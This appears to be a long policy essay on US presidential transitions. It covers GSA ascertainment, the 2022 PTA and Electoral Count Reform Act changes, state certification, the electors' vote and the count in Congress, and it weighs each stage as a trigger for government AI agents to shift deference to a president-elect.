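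In her letter of 23 November, Murphy gave "recent developments involving legal challenges and certifications of election results" as her reason for acting then. Daly, Miller and Jalonick (2020) report in *Formal transition to Biden administration authorized to begin as GSA issues statement* that on 21 November a federal judge threw out a Trump campaign suit to stop certification in Pennsylvania, and that Michigan certified Biden's victory the day she wrote. Murphy wrote that the PTA provided no standards, so she had looked to earlier disputed elections, and that her duty was to "ascertain, not impose" the winner. She denied that anyone in the executive branch had pressured her over the substance or timing of her decision. She described thousands of threats, including some against her pets, meant to make her act sooner.

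Trump then tweeted that he was recommending that "Emily and her team do what needs to be done". Baron treats this as contradicting Murphy's account of her independence. The tweet is weak evidence, because Trump posted it after her letter became public and may simply have been taking credit. Baron also cites press reports that Murphy had worried about how Trump would react.

While ascertainment was delayed, Biden's staff could not work inside the agencies or meet the officials in charge of the government's Covid-19 vaccine programme. Trump's officials had made the president's daily intelligence briefing conditional on ascertainment, so Biden did not receive it either. His team raised at least $10 million in private money to keep working. The Partnership for Public Service later concluded, in a report that Baron quotes, that the delay had kept the election looking disputed after the dispute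 was over.

The longer-term harm is much less certain. On the day Murphy acted, the Senate intelligence committee's vice chairman warned in a letter of "real harm to our national security" (Warner, 2020). Clyburn (2020), a House Democrat, warned of "potentially deadly consequences" for the pandemic response. A letter in *Chairman Nadler to GSA* (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2020) urged Murphy to free the FBI to help with background checks. These were predictions by her political opponents, and nobody had measured the damage. Morley writes that the delays of 2000 and 2020 left both new administrations at a substantial disadvantage for months, but the testimony he cites dates from 2000. Biden's team was also unusually well prepared. Daly and colleagues quote the head of the Partnership for Public Service, who called it the best equipped in recent memory.

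### Was Murphy following precedent?

The case against Murphy starts with the word "apparent". Congress wanted the winner to begin work before the result was official, and Fascell's 1963 explanation allowed for the possibility that the apparent winner had not really won. By 7 November the networks agreed on a winner and the states' counts showed the same candidate ahead, so two of Roth's three factors were present. The third was a concession, and waiting for one lets the loser decide when the transition starts. On 10 November a member of the Federal Election Commission told Murphy that she was "deeply disturbed" by the delay, in a personal letter posted by the FEC (2020).

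The comparison with 2000 also looks weak on the facts. A few hundred votes in one state decided that election, whereas in 2020 Trump needed to overturn the results in several states and was losing in court. Barram himself appeared on CNN on 19 November and, according to the headline cited by the National Task Force on Election Crises, said "it's clear" that Biden should be recognised.

Murphy's defenders also had an argument for waiting. Fascell had also told the House that an administrator in any doubt should do nothing until the Electoral College or Congress had decided, and the Justice Department had relied on those remarks in 2000. Barram had waited even after Florida certified. The Republican congressman Jody Hice wrote to Murphy on 13 November that the Constitution and precedent showed there was not yet an apparent president-elect, according to a press release in The Black Vault's *Congressional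 Letter Declaring no apparent President-Elect to GSA sent November 13, 2020* (2020). He expected her to act once the election was certified. She more or less did, without a concession and while lawsuits continued, so she acted on less than Barram had required.

Murphy's delay was probably wrong, though probably lawful. In 2000 Barram was unsure who had won Florida. By the middle of November 2020, the main uncertainty was when Trump would stop contesting the result. But the PTA set no deadline, and 2000 had shown that an administrator could wait five weeks without breaking it. In both years the delay helped the side that had appointed the administrator. Barram worked for a Democratic president whose vice president was the candidate still in court, and Morley cites reports that the White House had told the GSA to notify it before deciding anything. Both Barram and Murphy denied any bias. An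 AI system that followed the GSA would have repeated both delays, whatever the reasons for them.

### What Congress changed in 2022

Murphy had asked Congress to amend the PTA, and two years later it did. Baron had proposed a more independent decision-maker, a three-part test, and support for both candidates if there was no clear winner within a week. Morley wanted support for both after three days. Congress chose five days and wrote its own test. It left the decision with the GSA's administrator, a presidential appointee.

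Under the amended PTA, a winner can receive support in the first five days only through a concession. If more than one eligible candidate has not conceded by the fifth day, the government must treat all of them as apparent successful candidates. Each can then ask for offices, money and access to agencies. The administrator must send Congress a weekly report on what each side has received and how close each is to qualifying as the only winner.

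The administrator may return to a single candidate at any time from the fifth day, if it is "substantially certain" that this person will receive a majority of the electors' votes. The decision has to take account of three things:

- results in states where the courts have substantially resolved any serious challenge
- certified results, in states that have finished certifying
- results in other states where the winner is substantially certain on "the totality of the circumstances"

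News projections are not on the list, although the last item leaves room to consider them.

A candidate must be treated as the only apparent winner once they have won a majority of electoral votes on the states' certified results and all recounts and legal actions over those results have ended. Failing that, a majority when the electors vote in December is enough, and otherwise the declaration in Congress in January decides it. A state that can't certify its results, or that appoints two rival slates of electors, doesn't help any candidate reach a majority at the first two stages. The ECRA has separate rules on which certificates count.

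Under the new rules, candidates would have qualified for support earlier in both 2020 and 2000. In 2020 Biden would have qualified on 8 November, 15 days before Murphy's letter. Trump would also have qualified, but the PTA gives a sitting president almost no money to prepare for a second term. In 2000 Bush and Gore would both have qualified on 12 November, a month before Barram acted.

Baron noted that the old law did not address what would happen if the GSA recognised the wrong person. Under the amendment, the administrator's choice lasts only until somebody meets one of the mandatory conditions, which also override a concession. If Gore had made a final concession in 2000 and then won a recount, the support would have moved to him under the present PTA.

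The National Task Force on Election Crises expects that in a close race both candidates could still receive support for weeks, which would leave an agency's AI agents with two rival teams to brief. A loser can also prevent the first mandatory condition from being met by prolonging a lawsuit. Because the U.S. Congress wrote "any" legal action, even a hopeless suit by someone outside both campaigns might be enough on a literal reading. This delay ends when the electors vote, which in 2028 is not until 19 December.

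The wording on support is weaker than many summaries suggest. The administrator "is authorized to provide" services to each candidate and must "make efforts to ensure" equal access, so an unwilling administrator could probably still delay. Hogue adds that the amended PTA sets out criteria for an apparent successful candidate but doesn't expressly authorize any one official to decide who meets them.

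### A winner who didn't sign

The first election under the new rules did not test the five-day period, because Kamala Harris conceded on 6 November 2024, the day after the vote. The GSA announced that Trump was now eligible for post-election support, but that it could provide the services only "once the statutorily required agreement is signed" (GSA, 2024).

The PTA asks each candidate to make two agreements before the election, one with the GSA about offices and services and another with the White House about access to the agencies. According to Government Executive (2024), Trump declined to sign them throughout the campaign. His team could not send anyone into an agency until the agreements were in place and it had named the people who would go. Federal News Network's *GSA opens access to transition resources for Trump team* reported after the concession that he still had not signed the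 GSA agreement. The GSA's template covered services before and after the vote in one document, so a candidate who refused it in September had no separate agreement for services in November.

Congress had focused on stopping an incumbent from withholding help, and had given less thought to a winner who didn't accept it. Officials can't make a winner sign a transition agreement, and a team with enough private money may prefer to avoid the limits on donations that come with one. For at least a few days, the government recognised a winner whose staff had no right to enter its buildings.

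An AI system therefore needs more than recognition of the apparent winner before it shares files with the winner's team. An agent set to share documents with "the apparent winner's team" as soon as Harris conceded would have given them to people who had not yet accepted the confidentiality rules.

### How the early events do as triggers

| Event | Authority it transfers | Can it be reversed? | Who can delay or distort it? | Can software check it? |
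|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | None to any named person | The lead can change for weeks | Late ballots can make early totals misleading | The date, but not the winner |
| Projection | None | Yes, as in 2000 | News organisations | Easily, but outlets may disagree |
| Concession | Eligibility for support | Yes, as in 2000 | The losing candidate | With difficulty |
| GSA recognition | Eligibility for support | Yes, under the PTA itself | The GSA's administrator, within limits since 2022 | Usually, from a published statement |

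None of these events can justify a change of command, because none of them gives the winner any of the president's powers.

Access to information is different, because the PTA already makes it depend on recognition. For that limited purpose, the GSA's decision is the best of the four. It has a legal basis, and since 2022 the incumbent's appointee can no longer keep the winner's team ineligible for weeks by not deciding. An agency could let its AI agents brief the recognised team once the access agreement is signed, and the briefings would stop if recognition later changed.

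The PTA requires the administrator to publish reasons within 24 hours after choosing a single candidate or after one meets a mandatory condition. It does not require this when a concession settles the matter, as happens in most elections. The GSA did publish a statement in 2024, but an AI agent that waited for one would be relying on custom. Congress or the GSA could easily fix this by requiring the same notice in every case.

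Limits on the incumbent are harder to tie to any of these events. If an agent became more cautious about long-term commitments once the GSA recognised a rival, an administrator who disliked that restriction would have a new reason to delay recognition. In a year without a concession, the five-day mark would be a safer trigger, since its date is fixed and it doesn't require anyone to say who won.

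## Do state certification and the electors' vote settle who won?

By early December of an election year, most states have certified their results. Together, those results nearly always settle who will be president, but each state certifies only its own, and they do so on different days. An AI agent that waited for certification would have much better evidence than a network's call, but would have to wait about a month longer for it.

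### From the county to the electors

Results in every state are unofficial until they are certified, according to the *Overview of the 2024 Presidential Election Post-Election Process* (2024) from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which also helps states protect their elections. Counties usually certify first. In Arizona in 2024, county boards had until 21 November to finish their canvass and send it to the secretary of state, who had until 25 November to complete the statewide canvass, according to CBS News. Certification dates vary by state. Ballotpedia's *Election results certification dates, 2024* lists four states with dates within a week of the vote, twenty with dates in December, and four with no date in their statutes.

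Recounts, lawsuits over the result and, in some states, audits also have to fit in before the federal deadline, 36 days after election day. The Yale Law Journal essay *State Implementation of the Electoral Count Reform Act* (2023) contrasts Virginia, whose law requires recounts and contests to end in time, with New Hampshire, whose law had no deadline for finishing a recount. Colorado and Kansas changed their laws in 2023 to fit the federal deadline.

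Once the result is settled, the state's executive signs the certificate of ascertainment and must immediately send it to the Archivist of the United States, who runs the National Archives. The executive must also give the state's electors six duplicate originals. The electors vote separately for president and vice president, sign six records of their votes, attach a certificate of ascertainment to each and seal them. In 2024 they met on 17 December, and the sealed votes had to reach the designated officials by 25 December, according to the National Archives' *State Officials Key Dates*.

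### What makes a certificate conclusive

Until 2022 the deadline for states was optional. Under a law from 1887, Congress had to accept a state's electors if the state resolved its disputes at least six days before the electors met, a guarantee known as the "safe harbor". A state that missed the deadline lost only that guarantee. Wisconsin missed the deadline in 2020 because Trump's campaign was still in court over a recount. The state's supreme court ruled for Biden less than an hour before the electors were due to meet, and Congress counted Wisconsin's votes anyway.

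The Electoral Count Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in December 2022, made the option a duty. Section 5 of the U.S. Code's *Title 3—The President* now requires each state's executive to issue the certificate by the 36-day deadline, following state laws in force before election day. The executive is the governor unless the state had already given the job to someone else. Congress must then treat the certificate as "conclusive" about who the state's electors are.

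A governor could still refuse to sign, or sign for the loser. In either case the real winner "will almost certainly" sue, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *FAQs on State Implementation of the Electoral Count Reform Act (ECRA)*. If a presidential or vice-presidential candidate brings a federal claim about the certificate, a panel of two appeals court judges and one district judge must hear it ahead of other cases, in the district that contains the state capital. Whoever loses the case can ask the Supreme Court to review the judgment directly, and the schedule is meant to allow a final order by the day before the electors meet. In 2028 that leaves five days, from 13 to 18 December, unless the state certifies early.

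Susan Collins, a Republican senator who co-wrote the law, told the Senate that this route creates no new right to sue and only speeds up federal claims that candidates already have (Collins, 2022, *Electoral Count Reform and Presidential Transition Improvement Act*). She expected those cases to need little or no fact-finding. Recounts and arguments over individual ballots stay in the usual courts, at the usual speed.

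A state or federal court can order a certificate replaced before the day the electors meet, so until then the certificate is only provisionally conclusive. The text leaves a small gap even after that day, because a separate clause makes federal courts' rulings on federal questions about a certificate conclusive in Congress, with no cut-off date. A candidate who won such a ruling on 2 January would certainly argue that Congress had to follow it.

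The ECRA also has no stated penalty for late certification. If a state certified after the deadline but before its electors met, and nobody doubted the result, Congress might count the votes or reject them as untimely. According to the Yale Law Journal essay, the most likely outcome is a lawsuit to validate the late certificate.

Congress made certificates "conclusive" only for its own count of the electoral votes. The rule doesn't require the head of an agency, or an AI system that works for one, to treat anyone as president. An agency that used certificates to decide when to switch its deference would be borrowing the rule for a different purpose.

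### Adding up to 270

No state's certificate names a president. In practice, the certificates show which candidate the electors support, but the law doesn't require this.

A program would have to match electors to candidates in all fifty states and the District of Columbia, including Maine and Nebraska, which can split their electors between two candidates. It would then need a rule, such as triggering the switch as soon as the certificates at the National Archives, including any court-ordered replacements, appoint at least 270 electors for the same candidate.

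Because states certify at different times, the candidate who leads in certified electors can still lose. By 2 December 2020, 37 states and the District of Columbia had certified, and Trump led Biden by 168 electors to 148, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot Bulletin* (2020). An AI system that deferred to whoever was ahead would have chosen the loser. Two days later, California certified its 55 electors for Biden, bringing him to 279 in the Associated Press tally reported in WHYY's *Biden officially secures enough electors to become president* (2020). Edward Foley, an election law scholar, called this "the first milestone" with legal status, since everything before it had rested on projections.

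Ballotpedia's 2 December list of states still to certify did not include Colorado, but the Associated Press reported on 4 December that Colorado had not yet certified. People use "certified" for several steps, including a county's canvass, the state's official result and the governor's certificate, so an agency would have to specify which document counts as certification.

Biden's 279 also depended on Wisconsin's ten electors. Without them he would have had 269, one short of a majority. This risk passed within days as the remaining states certified. All of them had done so by 8 December, according to 270toWin's *Presidential Election Results Certification*, and Biden had 306. An agency could guard against such a risk by leaving out any state whose result is still in court, but then a loser could hold back the total by filing weak lawsuits in several states at once.

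Ballotpedia's dates and the lists of electors on The Green Papers, an election reference site, give the following running total for Trump in 2024. Most of the dates are deadlines in state law, so some states probably signed earlier.

| State date in 2024 | States Trump won | Electors | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–22 November | Oklahoma, South Dakota, Wyoming, South Carolina, Florida, Louisiana, Georgia, North Dakota | 79 | 79 |
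| 25–30 November | Arizona, Kentucky, Maine (one elector), Michigan, Utah, Idaho, Indiana, Nevada, North Carolina, Alabama, Alaska, Ohio | 107 | 186 |
| 1–6 December | Wisconsin, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska (four electors), West Virginia, Mississippi | 40 | 226 |
| 8 December | Texas | 40 | 266 |
| 10 December | Missouri | 10 | 276 |
| No date in the list | Pennsylvania, Tennessee | 30 | |
| 20 December | Arkansas | 6 | |

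Going by these dates, Trump passed 270 certified electoral votes on 8 December if Pennsylvania or Tennessee had certified by then, and on 10 December otherwise. Harris had conceded on 6 November, so the trigger would have come more than a month after the result was no longer in doubt, and at most three days before the federal deadline. Arkansas's date also shows why an agent shouldn't work from a calendar. It is three days after the state's electors voted, because state law allows the ordinary certification of results to run past the federal deadline for electors.

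The number of electoral votes needed to win can fall below 270. The Constitution requires a majority of the electors *appointed*, and under the ECRA, electors that a state fails to appoint don't count toward the total. If Pennsylvania failed to appoint its 19 electors, the total would be 519 and 260 votes would be enough. Since the total can only fall, 270 votes are always a majority. The cautious approach is to keep 270 as the threshold and, if nobody reaches it, wait for Congress.

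### What the electors' vote adds

The electors' vote usually matches the state certificates. In 2024 both showed 312 electoral votes for Trump and 226 for Harris. Most states legally bind electors to the winner of the state's popular vote, and the Supreme Court upheld such laws in 2020. Even so, seven electors voted for someone other than their party's candidate in 2016, which cut Trump's total from 306 to 304. That didn't change the outcome, but in a 270–268 election, one such vote by one of the winner's electors would leave the winner without a majority.

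The electors' vote is useful mainly for its date, which ends the period in which a court can replace a certificate under the main ECRA rule. A state whose electors miss that day probably loses its votes. In 2020 and 2024, an agent that waited for the vote would have switched one to two weeks later than one that relied on certificate totals, but it would have been much less likely to have to switch back.

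### Hawaii's two certificates

In 1960, Hawaii changed its certified winner after its electors had voted. Richard Nixon led John F. Kennedy by 141 votes in the first count, and the acting governor, a Republican, certified Nixon's three electors on 28 November. Democrats asked for a recount. According to Take Care's *How to Decide a Very Close Election for Presidential Electors* (2020), a state judge ordered it to begin on 14 December, and by the 18th, the day before the electors met, Kennedy was 55 votes ahead with the count unfinished.

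Both slates voted on 19 December, but only the Republicans had a certificate. The recount ended on the 28th with Kennedy ahead by 115 votes, or 105 in Take Care's account, and the judge entered judgment for his electors two days later. The governor's office hesitated over what to send to Washington. Two days before the count, it rushed out a letter telling Congress that a new certificate was on its way (Honolulu Star-Bulletin, 2000). The certificate arrived on the morning of the count. Nixon, presiding as vice president, proposed counting Kennedy's electors "without the intent of establishing a precedent", and nobody objected.

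Kennedy already had 300 electors and needed 269, so an agent that followed whoever had a majority of electors would have followed him throughout. If the presidency had depended on Hawaii, the same agent would have followed Nixon from late November and switched to Kennedy in January.

The law would probably produce a different result now. The judge ruled on 30 December, after the electors had met, so his order would come too late to replace the first certificate under the ECRA's main rule. The ECRA also removed the old section 6, which required governors to report a later court decision to Congress. Unless a federal court stepped in, Congress would have to treat Nixon's certificate as conclusive, even though Kennedy had won the recount.

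Take Care's account treats Hawaii as a model for close elections, with both slates voting while the count goes on. It objects that five weeks is too short for a full recount in a very close state. Some recounts have run longer. Washington's 2004 race for governor ended on 30 December, and Minnesota's 2008 Senate recount ended in January. In 2022 Congress chose greater certainty and accepted some risk that the certificate names the wrong electors. That risk is a real drawback for voters. Congress's choice is still probably the right one for an AI system, since a system that set aside a binding certificate because it trusted a recount more would be deciding the election itself.

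Hawaii came up again after the 2020 election, when Republicans in several states that Biden had won signed papers claiming to be the electors. Sixteen of them did so in Georgia, and their defence later cited Hawaii. The prosecutor, Fani Willis, answered that two recounts had confirmed Biden's victory in Georgia before the group met, according to Bay News 9's *Can 1960 Hawaii election get Ga. false electors off the hook* (2023). She added that Congress had counted Hawaii's Democratic votes because the governor certified them, and that the Georgia group had no such certificate. Another prosecutor later dropped the case, but an agent would still need Willis's distinction. A document that looks official proves little unless the agent can trace it to the state's executive, so the agent should read the copy at the National Archives and ignore any that a user sends.

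### When county officials refuse

A state needs certified results from its counties to finish its total. Since 2020 some county officials have used certification to protest, although most states give them no discretion over it. In November 2020 the two Republicans on the board of canvassers in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, voted against certifying and deadlocked the board. They changed their votes the same evening, under public pressure and without a court order.

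In 2022, courts ended two counties' refusals to certify election results. In June, commissioners in Otero County, New Mexico, declined to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify it, and they complied two days later. In November, supervisors in Cochise County, Arizona, let the certification deadline pass. A judge gave them until the end of the day on 1 December, and they certified that afternoon. Prosecutors later charged two of the supervisors.

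The usual remedy is a writ of mandamus, which orders an official to carry out a clear legal duty. It works quickly when the official has simply refused, but it is less suited to a dispute about which votes to count. After Pennsylvania's primary in May 2022, three counties left undated postal ballots out of their totals. The state sued in July, and in August, three months after the vote, a court ordered the counties to include them. Judges would move faster in a presidential election, but the 36-day limit leaves little time to settle such a dispute.

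In October 2024 a Georgia judge ruled that county officials must certify election results even if they suspect fraud or error. Every state then certified its presidential electors. This was an easy test, because most of the officials who had earlier refused to certify were on the side that won.

A county's refusal to certify should not by itself change anything for an AI agent. The agent would count the state only when the governor's certificate arrived, and would have no reason to judge the county's complaint.

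### South Korea and Romania

In South Korea, certification can transfer power immediately. The Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol in April 2025, and voters chose Lee Jae-myung on 3 June. Lee's term began when the National Election Commission confirmed his victory at 6:21 the next morning, with no transition period. He became commander-in-chief before his inauguration ceremony.

That rule applies because the office was vacant. After an ordinary South Korean election, the winner waits until the predecessor's term expires, as Yoon did in 2022. An agent told to switch when the commission confirms the winner would have switched at the right time in 2025 but two months early in 2022. The commission also declares one national result, so nobody has to add up certificates from different states.

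Romania's Constitutional Court reversed its own decision within days. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly led the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. The court ordered a recount, then validated the round on 2 December. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence reports that described a coordinated online campaign for Georgescu. On 6 December the court annulled the whole election, two days before the runoff and after some Romanians abroad had begun voting in it. Romania held the election again in May 2025.

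The validation had only sent two candidates to a runoff, so an AI system would have had no winner to defer to. Still, a decision by the country's highest authority on elections lasted just four days. How final a certificate is depends on whether anyone can still reopen it, so the ECRA's cut-off at the electors' meeting matters more than the word "conclusive".

### How the certificates and the vote do as triggers

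Neither state certification nor the electors' vote gives the winner any power over the government, even when it obliges the GSA to recognise a single candidate. An agent that began taking the winner's orders when the electors vote on 19 December 2028 would be doing so 32 days before the winner takes office.

The electors' vote is harder to reverse than the state certificates, and both are far harder to reverse than a projection or a concession. Congress still has to count the electors' votes, and members can object. For someone who expects a close or bitter election, the electors' vote is a better point to switch deference than the moment a candidate's certified states first reach 270 electoral votes.

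The incumbent has no formal part in state certification or the electors' vote. Governors, county boards and judges could delay either one, but they are spread across the country and answer to different voters. In 2024 no single governor could have kept Trump below 270 electoral votes, since he would have had 272 even without Texas. A candidate with a narrower win might need the votes of a state with a hostile governor, and would then have to rely on the courts. Nobody has yet used the ECRA's three-judge procedure to settle a presidential election, so its five-day timetable is untested.

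Software can check the records, but it takes some work. The National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results* page links to each state's certificate, but the Archives posts the electors' votes only as they become available, so an agent might learn of the vote days after it happened. Federal law also lets each state choose the layout of its certificates. A person should probably compare the agent's total with the documents before anything depends on it.

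State certification and the electors' vote come too late to determine when the winner gets access to information, because a transition team that waited until mid-December would lose more time than Bush did in 2000. They are better suited to triggering limits on the incumbent. For example, agents could start sending irreversible commitments to a senior official for a second review on 19 December. That would cover the five-year funding agreement due for signature on 12 January, and the incumbent's appointees would still have the final say.

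## What does the count in Congress add?

Nobody with legal authority declares a national winner until 6 January, when Congress counts the electors' votes and its presiding officer announces the result. An AI agent that waited for this announcement would not have to add up the votes itself, but switching its deference then would still be two weeks too early, because the incumbent holds office until 20 January.

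### Inside the joint session

Under the Twelfth Amendment, the president of the Senate, who is the vice president of the United States, opens the electors' certificates in front of both houses, "and the votes shall then be counted". The amendment doesn't specify who counts the votes or who settles a dispute. In 1833 Justice Joseph Story, whom Sunstein quotes, complained that its drafters seemed to have assumed no dispute could arise.

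Congress later filled the gap with section 15 of Title 3, which the *Electoral Count Reform and Presidential Transition Improvement Act of 2022* rewrote. Both houses meet in the House chamber at 1 p.m. The vice president opens the certificates in alphabetical order of the states and hands them to four tellers, two from each house, who read out the votes. Members can object after each state. The tellers then total the votes and the vice president announces the result, which the law treats as "a sufficient declaration of the persons, if any, elected".

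The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Session of Congress for Counting Electoral Votes for President* (2024) points out that Congress only verifies and counts the electoral votes the states send, though people often call this certifying the election. The two houses sit in the same room for the count, but they have to separate to debate or vote on an objection.

### 1877 and the law that followed

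In December 1876 rival groups of electors met in Florida, Louisiana, South Carolina and Oregon, and each group sent its votes to Washington. Senator Roy Blunt recalled this at the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's hearing *The Electoral Count Act* (2022). The disputed votes decided the election, and Congress had no rule for choosing between two sets of votes from one state.

A Republican Senate and a Democratic House could not agree, so they gave the disputes to a commission of senators, representatives and Supreme Court justices. The commission decided the main ones by eight votes to seven, along party lines, for the Republican, Rutherford Hayes. Congress finished the count on 2 March 1877, two days before the outgoing president's term ended, and declared Hayes the winner by 185 votes to 184. Sunstein writes that Hayes had lost the popular vote and probably the electoral vote.

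That count took 29 days. A count of the same length that started on 6 January would end on 4 February, more than two weeks into the new term.

Congress took another decade to pass the Electoral Count Act of 1887. The act left most disputes to the states. If a state still sent rival sets of votes and the two houses disagreed about them, Congress had to count the set the governor had certified. The act was badly drafted, and it let one representative and one senator together force both houses to stop and debate a state's votes for up to two hours.

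### 2021

Before the count of 6 January 2021, Trump pressed his vice president, Mike Pence, to refuse certified votes for Biden. Senator Amy Klobuchar said at the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration hearing that Trump's allies in Congress had also planned to object to six states' votes. Before they knew of any attack, she and Senator Roy Blunt had expected the objections to occupy Congress for at least 24 hours.

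The senators arrived in the House chamber at 12:59 p.m., according to the Congressional Record's *Counting Electoral Votes* (2021). Arizona, the third state alphabetically, drew the first objection, and the houses separated to debate it. Trump's supporters then broke into the Capitol and, by Klobuchar's account, got within 40 feet of Pence. When the Senate met again, its majority leader, Mitch McConnell, said it would "not be intimidated", according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Agreement* (2021).

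Both houses rejected the Arizona objection. House members tried to object to several more states, but no senator would now join them until Josh Hawley did so for Pennsylvania. Both houses rejected that objection too. The count ended at 3:41 a.m. on 7 January, nearly fifteen hours after it began, according to the website Democracy in Action.

The delay caused by the mob would have done little harm to an AI system waiting for the result, because thirteen days of Trump's term remained. Pence could have done more damage by throwing out certified votes and announcing that Trump had won. The system would then have received a false result from the proper official, at the proper place and time. An AI system that relies on the announcement should therefore compare the announced totals with the certificates at the National Archives and refer any difference to a person.

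### What the 2022 rules changed

The ECRA limits the vice president to "solely ministerial duties" during the count and gives them no power to settle a dispute alone. Sunstein thinks the old law already ruled out what Trump wanted from Pence, but the new wording is much harder to misread. Vice presidents often have a personal stake in the result. The Congressional Research Service notes that Richard Nixon in 1961 and Al Gore in 2001 announced their own defeats, and George H. W. Bush announced his own victory in 1989.

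An objection now needs the signatures of one-fifth of each house, which is normally 87 representatives and 20 senators. Susan Collins told the hearing that her group took this fraction from the Constitution, which lets one-fifth of the members present in either house demand a recorded vote. Only four properly signed objections had reached a debate since 1887, and the Congressional Research Service gives the votes on each:

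| Year | Votes objected to | House, for and against the objection | Senate, for and against the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | One North Carolina elector | 170–228 | 33–58 |
| 2005 | Ohio | 31–267 | 1–74 |
| 2021 | Arizona | 121–303 | 6–93 |
| 2021 | Pennsylvania | 138–282 | 7–92 |

Even if everyone who voted for these objections had signed them, only the one from 1969 would have met the new threshold. In 2021 the objections had enough votes in the House but far too few in the Senate.

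One-fifth of each house can force a debate on an objection, but rejecting a vote takes a majority in each house. A united minority party could still slow the count by objecting to many states. However, the ECRA limits debate to two hours per state in each house, and Title 3 bars either house from taking any further recess once the count has run for five days. Objections to every state and the District of Columbia would take up to 102 hours of debate, so the count would probably still end well before 20 January.

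The ECRA also allows only two grounds for an objection: that a state's electors "were not lawfully certified", or that an elector's vote "has not been regularly given". A vote might not be "regularly given" if the elector took a bribe, voted on the wrong day, or chose someone too young to be president. Neither ground covers alleged fraud by voters or election officials, according to the National Task Force on Election Crises' *The Electoral Count Reform Act and the Process of Electing a President*. Those complaints belong in the courts, weeks before Congress counts the votes.

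However, Congress did not define "regularly given", and members have stretched the phrase before. In 2005 they used it to complain about long queues at Ohio polling stations, and in 2021 about a court order that had extended Arizona's deadline for registering to vote. Two legal scholars cited by the Congressional Research Service, Derek Muller and Richard Pildes, think it covers only what happens after a state has appointed its electors. Their reading is better, because a broader one would make the rule on lawful certification almost redundant. But members of Congress apply the phrase, and section 15 doesn't provide for a court to correct them.

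### How the grounds change the majority

The ground on which Congress rejects a state's electoral votes can decide who wins, because it can change the number needed for a majority. If both houses find that the state's electors were not lawfully certified, those electors drop out of the total, as if the state had never appointed them. If the houses find instead that the votes were not regularly given, Congress doesn't count the votes, but the total stays the same.

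Suppose one candidate has 275 electoral votes and the other has 263, and both houses uphold an objection to a state that gave the leader 10 votes. The leader is left with 265. If the objection was about certification, the total falls from 538 to 528, a majority is 265, and the leader still wins. If it was about how the electors voted, a majority is still 270 and nobody has won.

An elector who doesn't vote also stays in the total used to calculate a majority. One of the District of Columbia's three electors cast no vote in the 2000 election, but George W. Bush still needed 270 of 538, and he received 271.

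Software can do this arithmetic easily, but its input must include which objection Congress upheld, as well as how many votes each candidate has left.

### 2025

Michigan Public (2025) notes that the 2024 election was the first that Congress counted under the ECRA. Vice President Kamala Harris presided over the announcement of her own defeat. No one objected, and News From The States reports that the count took just under 40 minutes.

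This count barely tested the new rules on objections, because the loser had conceded two months earlier and nobody in Congress wanted to contest the result. Congress also didn't follow the new law exactly. Section 15 requires the presiding officer to call for objections after each state, but the Congressional Record (2025) shows the tellers going from Alabama to Wisconsin without Harris asking once. Earlier vice presidents often left the question out too. The omission does no harm when nobody wants to object, but a program that checked every step against the statute would have flagged a valid count as irregular.

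### If nobody has a majority

When no candidate has a majority of electoral votes, the Twelfth Amendment has the House choose the president from the top three candidates. Each state's representatives share one vote, so Wyoming's only representative has the same voting power as California's 52 combined. A candidate needs the votes of 26 states to win. The Senate chooses the vice president from the top two candidates, with one vote for each senator.

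Since the Twelfth Amendment took effect, the House has chosen a president once, in 1825, and the Senate has chosen a vice president once, in 1837, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contingent Election of the President and Vice President by Congress* (2009). Members of Congress have proposed giving every representative a vote of their own in such an election, but none of those proposals got past committee.

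The House elected in November makes the choice, not the outgoing one. This was one aim of an early version of the Twentieth Amendment, according to a 1926 House report. Voters have therefore at least had a recent say in who decides, although a party can win most House seats without controlling most state delegations.

An AI agent shouldn't treat the end of the count as proof that somebody has been elected, because the vice president may have announced that nobody has a majority. The agent would then have to wait for the House to choose a president. It shouldn't assume that the candidate with the most electoral votes will win there. In 1825 the House chose John Quincy Adams over Andrew Jackson, who had more electoral votes. If the House is still deadlocked on 20 January, the newly elected vice president acts as president until the House chooses one, according to the Congressional Research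 Service (2004).

### When the winner becomes president-elect

The Constitution gives the title "president-elect" a legal effect, though newspapers use it from election night. Under the Twentieth Amendment, if the president-elect has died by the start of the presidential term, the vice president-elect becomes president. The amendment doesn't define when someone becomes president-elect.

Most scholars think the winner becomes president-elect when the electors vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Elections* (2020). Their best evidence is the 1932 House committee report on the Twentieth Amendment, which describes the winner as president-elect "as soon as the votes are cast", whether or not Congress has counted them. Others doubt that there is a president-elect until Congress counts the votes and declares the result.

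The disagreement matters if the winner dies between those two dates. Suppose the winner of the 2028 election dies on 28 December, nine days after the electors vote. On the majority view, the running mate becomes president on 20 January. On the other view, there was no president-elect to succeed, and Congress would meet on 6 January with a majority of the electoral votes cast for a dead candidate and no clear rule for handling them.

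After Horace Greeley lost the 1872 election and died, three electors still voted for him, and Congress refused to count their votes. If Congress did the same with votes for a winner who had died, nobody would have a majority and the House would choose the president.

Greeley is a weak precedent for a candidate who was alive when the electors voted. An elector who votes for a living, eligible candidate has presumably voted regularly, and the ECRA bars Congress from rejecting a vote that was "regularly given". The majority view therefore fits both the current law and the 1932 report better.

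The two sides agree about deaths outside that period. If the winner dies before the electors vote, there is no president-elect yet. The party's national committee would name a replacement, whom the electors might not support. If the winner dies after the count, the running mate takes the winner's place.

An agency preparing its AI systems for a handover should therefore record the names of both the president-elect and the vice president-elect, and what happens if one of them dies. If the president-elect died, an agent that had only that name could still be waiting on 20 January for someone who would never take office.

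### Could Congress ignore its own law?

Sunstein thinks the strongest constitutional objection to these rules is that one Congress cannot bind the next. If that is right, the members who meet in January 2029 could decide that the ECRA doesn't apply to them. Some of the members who voted for the 1887 act similarly regarded it as a rule agreed between the two houses, which later members would have a moral but not a legal duty to follow. The scholar Vasan Kesavan goes further, arguing that the Constitution never gave Congress the power to pass such a law.

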